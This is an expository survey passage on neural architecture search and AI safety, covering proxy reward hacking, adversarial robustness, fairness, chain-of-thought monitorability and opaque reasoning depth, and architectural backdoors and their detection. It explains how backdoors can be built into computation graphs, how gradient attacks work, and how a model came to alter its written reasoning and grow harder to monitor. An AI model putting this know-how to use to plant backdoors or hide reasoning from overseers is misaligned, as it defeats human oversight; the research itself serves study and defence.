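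Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy, one that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) do not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on a line, so the theorem doesn't cover a choice between two policies. If one of the two scores higher under the true reward, an unhackable proxy must also score it higher or score both equally. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned proxy is unhackable, but only for a set of two policies, the best policy under the proxy and a reference policy.

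So calling a proxy safe means little without specifying the candidates. A search that ranks 15,625 finished networks compares a finite set, whereas training each network adjusts continuous weights and can change its behaviour very slightly. A proxy could be safe for the search (the outer loop) but hackable in training (the inner loop), which is one reason to consider small search spaces as a safety measure. However, the finite theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. The attic-only proxy is hackable even among eight policies, and telling it apart from the safe one requires knowing the true reward.

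*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be, since one misranked pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it. For example, a reward for washing dishes gives no credit for solving climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues also considered only environments with finitely many states and actions.

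*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart when the reward is correct but the simulator that produces the scores is wrong about what actions cause. The paper does limit the size of these misrankings. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the simulator's probabilities are off by at most δ, and the effective planning horizon is H steps, then the simulator and reality cannot disagree about which of two policies is better by margins that both exceed about δH². With δ = 0.001, that limit is 0.1 points out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10 steps, and 10 out of 100 for a horizon of 100.

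### The same proxy optimised through weights, selection and prompts

How a flawed proxy causes harm also depends on what the optimiser can change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compares three ways to optimise a language model against the same proxy: updating its weights, sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and revising a prompt that stays in use. The paper presents a mathematical framework and no new experiments on language models. Its main example is an imaginary model with five possible outputs and two alternative proxies.

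| Output | Usual probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one, a. Wahi models weight training with a formula that can shift probability freely among the outputs, and models prompting as a limited shift along one fixed direction. The probabilities under selection have an exact formula, so they don't have to be approximated. At the strongest settings Wahi considers, the average true rewards are as follows.

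| Method | With proxy A | With proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Weights | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Selection, n = 4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Prompts | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With proxy A, moderate optimisation raises the true reward, which peaks at 0.666 for weights and 0.680 for selection, then falls as d and e become dominant. Prompting avoids most of this fall because its limits keep it from concentrating on e. With proxy B, the same limits give no protection because the overrated output is already common. The final figures depend on how far Wahi pushed each method, so they are not a ranking of the methods by safety.

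Two general results explain part of the pattern. First, if one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its maximum gap between proxy and true reward is at least as large as the other's. Second, staying close to the original model limits how much the gap can change. The change is at most M√(d/2), where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, and M is the range of the proxy's errors. With M = 2 and d = 0.02, the limit is 0.2. However, moving farther does not always produce a larger gap. In one of Wahi's counterexamples, a set of policies that reaches a distance of 0.280 has a maximum gap of 0.33, while another that reaches only 0.013 has a maximum gap of 0.40 because it moves towards the proxy's error. Restricting a prompt's length does not limit this distance, since a one-line instruction can change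 behaviour substantially.

Wahi also recalls earlier work on a production system, where a revised prompt raised a judge model's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. This is evidence that a prompt can raise a score without improving what the score is meant to measure, but it is not a controlled comparison with the other methods. The five-output model leaves out long interactions and learned evaluators, and its stand-ins for training and prompting are not evidence of how often real systems go wrong.

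The formula for selection also applies to a search that draws trained networks at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 0.5% of the networks, like output e under proxy A, score perfectly but perform poorly in practice. The search selects one of these networks whenever it draws any, which happens about 5% of the time in a search over 10 networks and more than 99% of the time in a search over 1,000.

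## How far architecture decides what a network learns

The argument for architecture search assumes that the data and the training objective determine a network's weights. When more than one solution fits the data, the architecture and the starting weights can both influence which one training reaches. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares their effects by varying both across 430 networks trained on three kinds of task.

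### Four architectures, two ways to start

The networks came in four types. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) consists of fully connected layers, and a convolutional network (CNN) uses convolutions. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes its input piece by piece and keeps a running memory, while a transformer compares all the pieces with one another at once.

Some networks started from random weights. For the others, an outer loop called Meta-SGD chose the starting weights by practising on many small tasks. On each task it took a single training step,

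w′ = w₀ − α ⊙ ∇L(w₀),

where w₀ = the starting weights, α = a list with one step size per weight, ∇L = the gradient of the task's loss, and ⊙ = multiplication entry by entry. It then measured the loss of w′ on further examples from the same task, and adjusted w₀ and α so that one step would work better next time. The randomly started networks got up to 200 ordinary training steps instead. By then they had converged or begun to overfit.

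The first task was to learn a concept. The 16 objects differed in colour, shape, size and pattern, and a concept was a rule about these features, such as "red and striped". After learning from five labelled images, the networks reached the following accuracies.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned start, 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% |
| CNN | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% |
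| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% |

Replacing random starting weights with meta-learned ones reduced the gap between the best and worst architecture from 8.2 points to 3.5. It also raised scores by 12.5 to 18.8 points, more than any change of architecture did. However, the gap shrank only because the meta-learned weights made up for what the MLP's design lacked. The other three architectures were within 0.2 points of each other with random weights and within 1.6 points with meta-learned ones.

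The second task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. A network saw five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to identify the character in new examples. Random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Meta-learned on all 30 alphabets | Meta-learned on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| CNN | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
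| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

With random initial weights, the transformer scored 62 points below the CNN. Meta-learning on all the alphabets reduced the gap to 5 points, but meta-learning on ancient alphabets alone left it at 34. The small number of ancient alphabets does not explain the larger gap, because seven Middle Eastern alphabets worked almost as well as all 30. Bencomo and colleagues attribute the CNN's resilience to its built-in treatment of space, which does not depend on the alphabets used in meta-learning. The LSTM remained far behind even after meta-learning, so the gap between the best and worst architectures was 65 points with random initial weights and 69 with meta-learned ones.

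In the third task, a network had to infer the function "the remainder when x is divided by m" from noisy examples, with x between 0 and 99. Networks trained on odd values of m did fairly well on even ones. With 20 examples and image input, their mean squared errors were between 0.9 and 2.5. Networks trained on m from 1 to 20 and tested on m from 21 to 40 had errors between 62 and 89. Always guessing the correct function's average value gives an error of about 80.

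Every architecture failed on these distant tasks, and networks with meta-learned starting weights did worse than those with random ones. Even with an example for every value of x, the meta-learned networks had errors between 54 and 92, while the randomly started ones had errors between 43 and 51 after a single step. Plots of one meta-learned LSTM show it fitting curves like those of the small moduli it was trained on, although the examples indicated a different function.

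Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains a network only weakly compared with its starting weights, except where the network has to generalise far beyond its practice tasks. Their networks were small, with at most eight layers, and the experiments measured accuracy, not aims. The result partly supports and partly weakens the safety argument. Very different architectures can learn nearly the same function, so we can infer little about what a network has learned from its architecture alone. But networks with the same architecture and task data also behaved differently when their starting weights differed, so the data and the objective do not determine the learned weights by themselves.

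### Starting weights are bias and weights at once

Starting weights do not fit the division between what a search chooses and what training chooses. They are numbers inside the network, not part of its architecture, but they are set before the network sees any data from its task. They also influence which solution it finds, so, like the architecture, they are an inductive bias. Bencomo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a network with meta-learned starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000.

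A search that includes starting weights can reach more functions than a search over architectures alone. An architecture search can select only functions that training produces from ordinary starting weights. If the search also sets the starting weights, w₀, and no training follows, it can select any function the architecture can represent. Real cases lie in between, depending on how much of the starting weights' influence survives training.

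Suppose a network has a weight w, the task's loss is (w − 1)², and the step size is 0.1. Each step leaves 80% of the distance between w and 1, so about 11% of the original distance remains after ten steps and about 1% after twenty. A second weight that doesn't affect the loss on any of the task's examples always has a zero gradient, so it keeps its starting value throughout training unless regularisation shrinks it. A behaviour that the task's data never trigger could survive in the same way. Meta-SGD can also keep a weight fixed by setting its step size to zero, so Meta-SGD is partly a search over learning rules.

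Fine-tuning raises the same problem on a larger scale. When a company trains a pretrained language model further on customer-support conversations, it can regard the pretrained weights as a bias that existed before its own data, while the laboratory that built the model can regard them as the result of training on a chosen objective. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them depends only on where one says the inner loop begins.

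If the company tries eight pretrained models and keeps the one that does best after fine-tuning, it is running an outer loop over starting weights. The choice conveys only three bits, but each candidate already contains everything it learned in pretraining. The premise that people set the training objective must then hold for pretraining too, and the company may know little about how that was done.

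### Why fast learners are easier to attack

Architecture can also change properties that the search never scored, such as resistance to adversarial attacks. In these attacks, someone makes a classifier mislabel an image by altering it too slightly for people to notice. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared architectures from ten search methods, including random sampling, with seven hand-designed ones, training them all in the same way. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the searched networks were slightly more accurate (96.7–97.2%) than the hand-designed ones (95.1–96.8%).

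The attacks succeeded more often against the searched networks. More than 90% of attempts on them succeeded when the attacker aimed for a network's second most likely class, and more than 75% did when the attacker aimed for the least likely class. In a related test on 1,000 images, over 300 produced successful attacks on seven of the searched networks, while fewer than ten did so on all seven hand-designed ones. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the searched group contained more than seven networks. Corrupted training data also reduced the searched networks' accuracy more, by about 4 extra points when 20% of the labels in CIFAR-100 were randomly changed.

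Pang and colleagues trace the weakness to the way searches save compute.

1. Many methods judge candidates early in training, and DARTS does so after a single step on the weights.
2. Early judging favours architectures whose loss falls quickly at the start of training.
3. These architectures tend to have a smooth loss, meaning that the gradient changes slowly from one point to the next. A step along the gradient therefore keeps working for longer.
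4. They also tend to have low gradient variance, meaning that different examples give similar gradients. Before training, the variance in the searched networks was less than a hundredth of that in the hand-designed ones.
5. An attacker uses gradients too, but changes the pixels to raise the loss instead of changing the weights to lower it. Smooth loss and reliable gradients make this easier.

The attack in these tests, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

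x ← x + η · sign(∇ₓL),

where x = the image, η = a small step size and ∇ₓL = the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. After each step it pulls the image back within a fixed distance of the original. Pang and colleagues prove that, for networks with normalised weight matrices, a loss that is smooth in the weights is also smooth in the input.

The researchers also tested the explanation by changing an architecture. Searched cells tend to be wide and shallow with many skip connections, which help a network learn quickly. When they deepened the DARTS cell and replaced its skip connections with convolutions, the success rate of attacks aimed at the second most likely class fell from 100% to 82%. For attacks aimed at the least likely class, it fell from 86.7% to 65.6%. But the new network performed worse with corrupted training labels.

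In *On Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, but only under strong attacks. They compared five hand-designed networks with five searched ones, and trained none of them to resist attacks.

| Networks | Accuracy on unaltered images | After a one-step attack | After PGD, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 93–95% | 50–54% | 20–26% |
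| Searched | 97–98% | 52–66% | 3–11% |

Testing only the one-step attack would have made the searched networks look slightly more robust. On ImageNet, the hand-designed networks did better under every attack.

The cause of the gap is less certain than its existence. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, describe a search method that treats a smooth loss around the input as a sign of robustness, the opposite of what Pang and colleagues' account suggests. Jung and colleagues found that such measures track robustness well for very small changes to an image, but not for larger ones. Both effects are possible because a smooth loss rises less sharply around an image, which protects the network, but also gives the attacker a more dependable direction in which to change the image. Pang and colleagues explain why attacks find a searched network's weak points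 so easily, but they do not show that hand-designed networks have fewer of them.

Jung and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that architecture matters here. They attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201. The benchmark contains 15,625 cells, but dropped and skip connections make many of them equivalent. Among networks with the same number of weights, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. A network's rank on one kind of image corruption was a poor predictor of its rank on another.

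Automated search can produce robust networks. *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (2024) describes a search that scored architectures on both accuracy and resistance to attack, for networks trained on images altered to mislead them. The resulting architectures did well on both measures, and the paper disputes the view that searched networks are inherently less robust on harder tasks.

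### Fairness in face recognition

Face recognition systems convert each photograph into a list of numbers and match it with the photographs in a collection whose numbers are closest. Some systems are 10 to 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Black or Asian people than for white people, according to a report cited in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022). Engineers commonly blame the training data, but Dooley and colleagues asked whether the architecture also contributes.

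Researchers trained 29 published architectures in 355 runs on gender-balanced subsets of two large face datasets. For each test photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the system ranked as closer matches than the right person. They measured unfairness by rank disparity, the difference between the average counts for men and women. Among runs with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.113 on one dataset and 0.291 on the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Searching for accuracy alone would therefore give little control over fairness.

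The researchers then searched over 729 architectures together with training settings, scoring candidates on both error and disparity. On VGGFace2, the larger collection, the network they found had an error of 3.66% and a disparity of 0.23. The hand-designed network on which they based the search space had 3.56% and 0.27, so the new network was fairer but slightly less accurate. A separate classifier could infer a person's gender from the new network's last layer 70% of the time, compared with 86–91% for versions of the hand-designed network.

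Dooley and colleagues conclude that bias is inherent in the architectures. This goes somewhat beyond what their experiments show, because they also varied the loss function, the optimiser and the learning rate. They do cite earlier work in which untrained face recognition networks with random weights showed similar disparities.

### Reasoning that leaves no text

A language model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

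The opportunity depends partly on a limit in the standard transformer. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token (a word or part of a word), so longer reasoning has to go through the text it writes. Two newer designs relax this limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A latent-reasoning model carries hidden states (lists of numbers) from one step of reasoning to the next without turning them into words.

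Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much reasoning an architecture permits out of sight. Their measure is the longest chain of basic operations that does not pass through readable text. For a standard transformer it is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L = the number of layers, d = the width of the hidden state, S = the length of the text in tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. Running the layers twice per token doubles the depth to 9,840, and a thousand latent-reasoning steps would raise it to about 4.9 million. No open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues.

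Developers can calculate this depth before training, so a search could check it for every candidate. A search that scores only accuracy and compute would not penalize loops, and might select them because they save compute. But readability also depends on training. Sheffield and colleagues count text as readable only if the model started from weights pretrained on human-made material, so that its words began with their ordinary meanings. Later training can still make the text hard to follow without changing the calculated depth.

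The concern became public in September 2026. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI had used a looped design in part of its Astra model, which made the model cheaper to run. Several safety researchers Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

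Astra did turn out to be harder to monitor than earlier models. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, OpenAI tested whether models can alter their written reasoning on request, an ability that makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. Astra did so 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long. The rate had already risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly to Astra's lower monitorability, but say the cause is unclear.

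An architecture that looks opaque can also turn out to be fairly readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it up to 48 times, passing hidden vectors from one revision to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated that its opaque depth was 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. When they restricted each vector to a mixture of the eight most likely tokens at its position, the model performed as well as before. If people can read those intermediate tokens, the opaque depth falls to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. In direct tests, the two models were about equally easy to monitor.

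Engels and colleagues warn that this depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design, which pushes the vectors towards the representations of words. Other latent-reasoning models lack a directly readable record. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes tools that turn hidden states into text. One of these tools recovers part of the computation in two such models when they do mathematics.

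### What "only a bias" should mean

An architecture is weak evidence about a system's goals. In CoinRun, agents with the same architecture could learn to seek the coin or to run to the right, depending on where the coin was during training. But none of the experiments on architecture here measured goals, so they do not rule out that some designs make one goal more likely than another. The Omniglot results are a reason for caution, because architecture mattered more when practice had covered only ancient alphabets, and a wrongly learned goal is also most likely to become apparent in unfamiliar situations.

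Architecture can substantially affect a network's robustness, fairness and legibility. Of two networks of equal size trained on the same images, one can be twice as accurate under attack as the other. A search can make such a choice even when it ranks candidates only by accuracy or speed. Developers who care about these properties have to include them in the score or test the selected network for them before they use it. That works only for the properties they think to measure, and even then a test can give false reassurance, as Devaguptapu and colleagues' one-step attack did.

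## Architectures that fix behaviour without training

Some architectures determine much of a network's function by themselves. This goes against the first premise of the argument for architecture search, which is that an architecture leaves the function open and the weights determine it. In *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, Gaier and Ha (2019) searched for such architectures, inspired by animals such as ducklings, which can swim and eat on their own shortly after hatching.

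### Networks that work with almost any shared weight

An ordinary architecture search trains each candidate before scoring it. Gaier and Ha wanted a score that depended on the architecture alone, so they tested each network with random weights and averaged the results. Varying every weight separately would take far too many tests, so they gave all the connections in a network the same weight, which left one number to vary.

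1. Start with a population of tiny networks that have no hidden nodes and only some of the possible connections from inputs to outputs.
2. Run each network on the task with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn, and average the results.
3. Rank the networks. In 80% of cases the ranking uses the average result and the number of connections, with fewer being better. In the other 20% it uses the average and the best single result, which gives larger networks a chance to survive until their extra parts pay off.
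4. Vary the best networks by inserting a node, adding a connection or changing the function that a node applies to its input. Then return to step 2.

The researchers tried this on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pole hinged to a cart and balancing it, walking on two legs over uneven ground, and driving a car round a track. They compared the resulting networks with standard designs from earlier work. The table gives the average reward over 100 trials.

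| Task | Network | Separate random weights | One random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | Searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Pole | Standard | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking | Searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking | Standard | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving | Searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving | Standard | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

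With every connection sharing one random weight, the searched pole network scored 55% of its fully trained score, while the standard network scored less than 1% of its own. The searched network has only 52 connections, so people can see how it works. One part of the wiring reverses the sign of the cart's position, which pushes the cart back towards the centre from either side. Another part pushes the cart while the pole hangs still. These two parts work against each other, and the resulting jolt swings the pole up. In this behavioural sense, the wiring gives the network an aim before any training.

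The method also worked on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, though less impressively. With a random shared weight, the network classified 82.0% of the test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. The best shared weight gave 91.9%, about the same as a linear classifier with thousands of trained weights. A small convolutional network reaches 99.3%.

Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" would not change the winning cell in NAS-Bench-201, but swapping "3" and "8" in the digit data would lead Gaier and Ha's search to different wiring, because the search had to learn the labels in place of training. It also tested many more networks than is practical in an ordinary search, with 960 in each of 4,096 generations, or about 3.9 million in all.

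These networks are still not a strict counterexample to the premise. When Gaier and Ha gave each connection its own random weight, the networks failed, because the wiring relies on weights with consistent signs. Each architecture's family therefore contains many functions that can't do the task. The search found architectures whose equal-weight networks, a small and easily sampled part of the family, mostly can do it. Gaier and Ha had first tried to search with separate random weights, and briefly thought they had succeeded until they found a bug that gave every connection the same value. The driving network also relied partly on training, because a separately trained network compressed each camera image into 16 numbers for it.

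*Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related experiment that kept the wiring and random weights fixed and evolved settings inside each neuron. Its best run on the pole task averaged a score of 892 after adjusting 396 numbers. An optimiser can evidently store behaviour in almost any part of a network that it is free to change.

### Learning by deleting connections

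In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues took a large network with random weights and deleted connections until the rest performed well, without changing any weights. Researchers call the pattern of remaining connections a supermask.

To find one, the method gives each connection a rating s, separate from its weight w. In each layer it keeps the connections with the highest ratings, for example the top 30%, and ignores the others. It then runs a batch of training images and updates all the ratings, including those of ignored connections:

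s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w,

where α = the step size, Z = the output of the node where the connection starts, I = the total input to the node where it ends, and ∂L/∂I = how the loss changes as that input grows. Suppose that α = 0.1, Z = 1, w = 0.5 and ∂L/∂I = −2, so a larger input would lower the loss. This connection contributes a positive amount, and its rating rises by 0.1. A connection whose rating rises often enough returns to the network.

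Ramanujan and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | Number of weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, 30% kept | Random | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Trained | 25 million | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50, 30% kept | Random | 7.6 million | 68.6% |

Within each layer, the random weights in these runs had the same size and differed only in sign. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the wide network reached 67.95%.

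A supermask specifies only which connections exist, so it counts as part of the architecture. But choosing 30% of 69 million connections can encode up to 61 million bits, compared with 13.9 bits for choosing a cell in NAS-Bench-201. Gradient descent on the ordinary training loss selected the supermask's connections, so the training objective shaped the wiring much as it usually shapes the weights.

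A supermask also works only with the random weights it was found for. A stencil cut to reveal a message on one page of random letters would likewise show gibberish on any other page. The network's behaviour depends on both the mask and those particular weights, whereas Gaier and Ha's networks still work when their shared weight changes.

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. Put simply, this is because sums of random numbers can approximate any weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.70, and the random network has four parallel connections with weights 0.90, −0.50, 0.31 and −0.24. Deleting the last one leaves a total of 0.71. Each extra connection doubles the number of possible subsets, so ten connections give 1,024.

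The random network does not have to be enormous either. According to *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020), the first proof needed a width that grew with d⁵l², where d and l are the target's width and depth. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises an improved result, in which the network needs to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with log(dl). For a target 1,000 nodes wide and 10 layers deep, d⁵l² is 10¹⁷ and the natural logarithm of dl is about 9, though the widths needed also depend on omitted constants and the accuracy required. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the proof to transformers. The theorems guarantee that a suitable subnetwork exists, but not that a search will find it.

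### Rewriting weights as architecture

A simpler example shows that an architecture can fix behaviour without training. A network with one weight, w, multiplies its input x by w. If the training examples pair 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, training sets w to 3. If the search space also contains the fixed operation "multiply by 3", an architecture with only that operation computes 3x and has no weights to train. Even a search space without constants may allow this, because adding the signals from three skip connections gives x + x + x.

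The same trick works for a network of any size. Take a trained network f(x; a, w\*), write each of its trained numbers into the graph as a constant, and call the new architecture a′. Its family then has a single member:

F(a′) = { f(·; a, w\*) }.

The computation is the same as before, and only the numbers that training may change are different. Defining an architecture as the graph without its weights still allows this, because a constant that training never adjusts isn't a weight. Whether architectures leave behaviour for training to determine therefore depends on what the search space can express.

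For some search spaces, we can prove that the architecture leaves certain behaviour to training. Every network in NAS-Bench-201 ends in a trained layer whose "cat" and "dog" rows can be swapped, so none of the 15,625 cells can determine which pictures the network calls cats. We lose this guarantee if the search space includes constants that the search can set freely after the last trained layer.

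An architecture can also fix one property and leave the rest to training. If the last operation in a network is min(·, 10), its output never exceeds 10, whatever the weights. A limit like this could protect people, but an attacker who can choose the architecture can also use it to hide harmful behaviour.

### Backdoors in the graph

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker can switch on with a particular input, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors by corrupting the training data or editing the weights. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) asked whether attackers could build one into the architecture instead. The threat is realistic because developers often copy architecture definitions from public code.

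The researchers prepared image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor, planted through the data, in the weights or in the architecture. They checked that all three worked on CIFAR-10. Then they replaced the weights with new random ones and trained the networks on a different task, recognising 12 celebrities. The trigger no longer had any special effect on networks with either of the first two backdoors. In networks with the architectural backdoor, the trigger cut accuracy by a factor of about eight, to the level of guessing.

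This backdoor could ruin the classifier's answers but could not force a particular wrong one, because an attacker who doesn't know the future weights can't tell which signals will come to represent which class. The same symmetry protects NAS-Bench-201. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) overcame this limit by showing that operations without trainable numbers can compute any true-or-false function of the input. An architecture can therefore produce a chosen answer to a trigger whatever the weights are. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with and without a backdoor from the same random seed ended up with exactly the same weights, so inspecting those weights could not have revealed which network had the backdoor.

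Langford and colleagues also asked 11 students and researchers to look for suspicious parts in the code of such models. The participants identified the backdoor in 37% of cases, and language models did better. The group was too small for statistical conclusions.

People designed the backdoors in these experiments, but Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find one by architecture search. They changed the score in DARTS to favour architectures that did worse when the trigger was present. The score improved, but the trigger did not change the predictions much, and fine-tuning removed its effect within a few passes through the data. They think the search space could not express the connections that a lasting backdoor needs.

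Pang, Li and colleagues had more success in *Neural Architectural Backdoors* (2022), searching the 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201. They scored each cell by how easily a second network could learn to alter images so that a classifier built from it gave the attacker's chosen answer. The table shows how often these alterations worked on CIFAR-10, first against the classifier used to train the second network, then after the researchers retrained that classifier from new random weights.

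| Architecture | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cell found by the search | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 59.7% | 31.2% |
| First random cell | 53.2% | 39.7% |
| Second random cell | 47.0% | 45.0% |

The attack often worked on the other architectures too, so the search seems to have found an unusually vulnerable cell rather than planted a distinct behaviour. Pang and colleagues suspect that some combinations of convolutions create shortcuts for recognising the altered images, but they have not established this. Even so, the choice of cell, which carries at most 13.9 bits of information, made the attack after retraining about twice as successful as it was on ResNet-18.

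### Detection and proof

Retraining a network from new weights on new data helps separate behaviour fixed by the architecture from behaviour the network learned. But retraining reveals a backdoor only if someone tests the right trigger, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys four other approaches. Defenders can compare a model's graph with its intended design, search for inputs that cause sudden changes in output, examine which parts of an input drive the decisions, or try to prove that no trigger exists. Comparison takes little compute but can miss logic spread over many parts of the graph. Proofs become impractical for models with more than roughly ten million parameters. A compromised compiler can also alter the graph after someone has checked it. Defenders can cut out a separate malicious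 branch, but removing logic that shares parts with the normal computation may reduce accuracy.

In their survey, Childress and colleagues conclude that practical defences at scale don't yet exist. Most public benchmarks test for corrupted data or weights, so they provide little evidence of how well these defences work against architectural backdoors. It is also unclear how common such backdoors are. A commercial scanner has flagged suspicious graphs in public repositories, but Childress and colleagues don't treat them as confirmed attacks, because nobody has publicly shown that their hidden branches can be triggered.

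Companies often process requests from several users together in one batch, and each user's answer should depend only on that user's input. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that can prove this holds by analysing the model's computation graph.

1. Give each user's input a numbered label, and give the weights a neutral one.
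2. Follow the labels through every operation, recording only the smallest and largest label that could have influenced each value.
3. Check the outputs. A value that depends only on user 3 carries the pair (3, 3). If user 5 could also have influenced it, the pair is (3, 5), and the users' data may have mixed.

Because the weights have neutral labels, retraining the model cannot invalidate the proof, but the proof covers only the input sizes that the program checked. Among 1,680 public model files, the program proved 361 safe, found leaks between users in 269, and reached neither verdict on the rest. The program needs fixed input sizes and a rule for each operation in the graph, and not every model meets those conditions.

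The 269 leaks were apparently accidental. They came from an operation that makes models run more efficiently by storing numbers less precisely. It sets the scale for those numbers using the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's input can slightly affect another user's result. Küchler and colleagues think the leaks may be hard to exploit.

### How much of the premise survives

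A defender of the premise can reply that people searched for or built these architectures specifically to hold behaviour. Gaier and Ha distinguish their work from ordinary architecture search, which looks for networks that train well. They write that nobody expects those networks to solve a task untrained. Their search had to drop the inner training loop, and supermasks need an optimiser that makes millions of choices about individual connections. Bober-Irizar and colleagues could not get a lasting backdoor out of DARTS, even with a hostile score.

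The reply works well for searches that combine standard trainable blocks, allow no free constants, end in a trained output layer and score candidates after training. NAS-Bench-201 is one example, and its architectures provably cannot determine what the labels mean. Most architecture searches described so far resemble it, so the premise is reasonably accurate about the answers their networks give.

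It is less reliable for properties that don't depend on the labels. Suppose a search ranks image classifiers by accuracy and speed, and its options include the operation behind the 269 leaks. The search could select that operation for its speed, and the accuracy test would probably not reveal that it mixes users' data. This could happen without anyone intending it, as it did when faster search methods favoured weak resistance to attack.

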